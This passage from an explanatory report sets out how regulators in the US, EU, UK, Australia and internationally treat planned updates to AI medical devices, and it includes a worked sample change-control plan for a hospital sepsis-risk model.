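The FDA describes three types of change that may suit a plan. The first improves performance by retraining the model on data from new patients in the same population, using the same kind of input. Recalibrating or refitting a risk model would usually fall under this type. The second changes the inputs, such as by accepting data from another make of scanner or adding age as a predictor. The third is a limited change in use, such as authorisation for a specific subgroup of the original population after retraining on more patients from that subgroup.

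A plan must keep the device's intended use the same. It should usually also leave the indications for use unchanged, meaning the stated conditions and patients the device is for. A maker could not use a plan to turn a model for adults into one for children, or a model that detects sepsis into one that chooses antibiotics.

The FDA illustrates the limit with a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets both conditions needs no new application. In another scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions of a future state.

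Makers must follow the plan's procedures as well as stay within its scope. If a maker skips the agreed tests for a significant change, that change probably needs a new application, even if the plan lists it. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device illegal to sell. Revising the plan usually requires a new application too. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports an FDA warning letter about unauthorised software changes to a patient monitoring device.

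A PCCP can cover planned releases or updates that the software makes automatically while in use. The FDA allows makers to propose automatic updates but notes in its guidance that they add complexity, suggests setting clear boundaries for them and recommends discussing them with the agency in advance. A hospital buying a device should find out which kind of update the device's plan allows. The FDA recommends that the public summary of an authorised device list the planned changes, the tests they must pass and how users will learn of them.

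### Rules outside the United States

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* on 6 August 2026. The document uses almost the same three parts as the FDA and also requires changes to stay within the original intended use. It applies to all medical device software, whether or not the software uses AI.

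The document is final but has no legal force. It warns that some jurisdictions may not accept PCCPs at all, and that others may prohibit versions adapted to a single hospital or patient. It is slightly more flexible than the FDA on revising a plan, noting that some regulators may allow minor revisions without a new authorisation. It suggests that makers worried about a delayed launch submit the plan with the first change to the device instead of with the original application.

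The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes that the maker specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment under the Act. As of December 2026, this provision does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act's original text applies the high-risk rules to these devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement.

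The EU's medical device regulation is a separate law that already applies. If a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) has approved a device's design, the maker needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. An exemption under the AI Act would not remove that requirement.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, published guiding principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023, but they are not law. Australian rules require makers to notify the body that certified them before making substantial changes. An FDA-authorised plan does not by itself authorise an update in the UK or Australia. A maker that sells in several countries should get each regulator's position in writing and release an update only where it has permission, even if that means supporting two versions for a time.

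### A sample plan for a sepsis model

Suppose that six hours after an adult is admitted, a model predicts their risk of developing sepsis in the next 48 hours. It has 24 coefficients and an intercept, and it alerts a nurse when the predicted risk is 10% or above. The hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, and sepsis develops in 5% of them, or 1,000. The numbers in this plan are examples, and each hospital would need to set its own.

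| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Watched measure | Ratio of observed to expected sepsis cases over the past six months, checked monthly, and the number of alerts, checked weekly |
| Trigger | A ratio below 0.85 or above 1.15, or a planned change in treatment, laboratory methods or records |
| Checks before updating | Data feed, recording of sepsis, and whether treatment prompted by alerts explains the gap |
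| Permitted updates | New intercept, new intercept and slope, or a refit with the same predictors at most once a year |
| Changes needing new authorisation | New predictors, outcomes, patient groups or alert thresholds, and any automatic learning |
| Minimum labels | 250 sepsis cases for recalibration and 1,000 for a refit, with outcomes known for at least 95% of admissions |
| Acceptance of a recalibration | On the next 5,000 admissions, a ratio closer to 1 than the current version's, and a confidence limit that rules out losing more than 2 net true positives per 1,000 |
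| Acceptance of a refit | On the next 10,000 admissions, a confidence limit for the gain in net benefit that is above zero |
| Earlier versions | The update must also have no lower net benefit than the original or any later version on the same patients |
| Subgroup limit | No loss of more than 5 percentage points of sensitivity in any group with at least 100 sepsis cases |
| Notice to users | Two weeks before release, with the reason, the expected change in alerts and the groups most affected |
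| Return to the old version | If over 1% of predictions are missing in a day, alerts double for a week, or net benefit is below the old version's after three months |

The description of modifications would list the permitted updates, and the protocol would contain most of the other rules. For the impact assessment, the hospital would work out who the update affects. If the model predicts a sepsis frequency of 5% but the true frequency is 4%, the correction lowers the intercept by about 0.23. Patients whose old predicted risk was between 10% and 12.3% would no longer trigger an alert. Clinicians should review a sample of these patients before the hospital submits the plan.

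The trigger is deliberately insensitive to small errors. If the model is still accurate, the chance of crossing a limit at any one check is below 0.1%. If sepsis becomes a fifth less common, the chance is about 90% once the six-month window contains only patients from after the change. Smaller errors could persist, so the hospital should also review the model every year.

The main weakness of this plan is that the faulty version stays in use for the three months or so the hospital needs to collect 5,000 test admissions. A company serving ten similar hospitals could collect them in about ten days. A single hospital might reasonably accept a smaller test for an intercept correction, which is easy to reverse, but it should decide that before the trigger occurs.

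The subgroup limit protects only large groups, because 5,000 admissions include about 250 sepsis cases. In a group with only 50 of those cases, passing or failing a 5-point limit would depend mostly on chance. For smaller groups, two clinicians could review every sepsis patient whom the old version flagged and the new one would miss. The plan should state whether these clinicians can stop the release.

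A named person on every shift should be able to switch back to the old version of the model, which should keep running silently for the first three months after the update. The version number should appear beside each prediction, so that staff investigating a missed case know which version made the prediction.

### How often makers have retrained authorised devices

Makers of AI devices have seldom retrained them on new data, at least according to public records. By 2024, they had reported retraining fewer than 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices, but had reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter.

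The true rate of retraining may be higher, because a maker can document a minor change internally without filing a new application. PCCPs will make the rate harder to measure, since an update that follows an authorised plan doesn't require a new application either. Someone counting applications could conclude that retraining had stopped even if it had become routine. A better count would use the version histories that makers give to users.

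Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, gives newer figures, though they don't cover retraining. Only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. So for most devices, a maker that retrains the model has no trial result showing that the original version helped patients.

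### Models that hospitals build for themselves

A PCCP belongs to a device's maker, so a hospital that buys a sepsis device cannot use the maker's plan to refit the model on its own. A hospital that expects to need local recalibration should ask the maker to include it in the plan. The IMDRF document says such a plan may also describe how the maker and the hospital will work together.

The rules are less clear when a hospital builds its own model. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

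Sepsis models are a difficult case because their predictions are urgent and often too complex for a nurse to check. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that uncertainty about which software is regulated leads developers to remove time-sensitive alerts and specific probabilities from their products. The foundation campaigns for lighter regulation, but the incentive it describes is plausible, and removing these features would make predictions less useful. Calibration would also be harder to monitor if the software stored only "high risk" and "low risk".

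The FDA relaxed some of its requirements for decision-support software on 6 January 2026. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that this makes safety research more urgent. The change also leaves more responsibility with hospitals. A hospital should get a legal opinion on whether each model is a medical device and keep it with the update plan, because a later update could change the answer. For example, adding an ECG signal as a predictor could turn exempt software into a medical device.

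Another US rule requires suppliers of certified health record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they provide, even if those tools are not medical devices. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories of information, including validation, ongoing maintenance and the update schedule, and opposes a proposal to remove the requirement. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring the same disclosures in their contracts.

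The EU waives many requirements for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale, and it must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that shares its sepsis model with a separate hospital trust could lose the exemption.

In 2026, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the plan. Such a framework could suit models that need frequent local updates, since a full application for each update would be excessive for a model used at a single hospital.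 However, the proposal does not address smaller hospitals with their own models, which tend to have fewer statisticians and engineers than academic centres.

A hospital can apply the sample plan to its own models, whatever the law requires. It also needs a register of every model in use, with an owner, a version number and a review date. Someone outside the team that built an update should also approve it. At a small hospital, this reviewer could come from a partner institution.

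### Locked and adaptive versions

A locked model gives the same prediction for the same inputs until someone releases a new version, while an adaptive model changes itself as it receives new data. The best argument for locking a model is that its test results describe the version used on patients. Clinicians can also learn a locked model's weaknesses, and investigators can reproduce its predictions after a patient is harmed. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* notes that liability is unresolved when an adaptive algorithm causes harm. It also argues that the FDA's approach to regulating devices throughout their life favours large companies, so plans that are expensive to write could leave hospitals with fewer suppliers.

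The case for adaptive models is that a locked model can become less accurate even if no one changes it. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) says that the FDA designed its system for static tools and that makers still have limited ability to update models without new applications, despite predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A model's accuracy can also vary between hospitals. In tests of models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays, the AUC fell by as much as 0.18 at new sites, and retraining on a site's own data raised it by up to 0.23.

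But retraining on data from new sites also made performance at the original site much worse. This result supports using different versions at different hospitals, which both the FDA and the IMDRF documents allow. It supports continuous learning less strongly, because a maker could lock and test each local version before releasing it. For most risk models, locked releases under a PCCP offer much of the benefit of adaptation while keeping each version fixed.

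Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, makes it harder to specify changes in advance. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the performance of these systems can change over time. Many devices that use generative AI depend on a general model from another company, and the device's maker would struggle to describe and test a change that its supplier has not yet planned.

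On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for views on how to assess the risk of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it contains 26 questions, and one part of its risk scale measures how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives software that produces a health risk score as an example of the least independent kind and software that prescribes a drug as an example of the most independent.

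The most important question about models that change is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. The trade would be reasonable only if monitoring could detect harm quickly and the maker had to act on it. Monitoring would provide little protection in the first year if the outcome took a year to confirm.

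The paper also considers letting the FDA receive a file of information about an underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A hospital buying a device built on such a model should therefore require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and to let the hospital stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

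The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, so makers of generative devices still have to follow the existing rules when they update a model.
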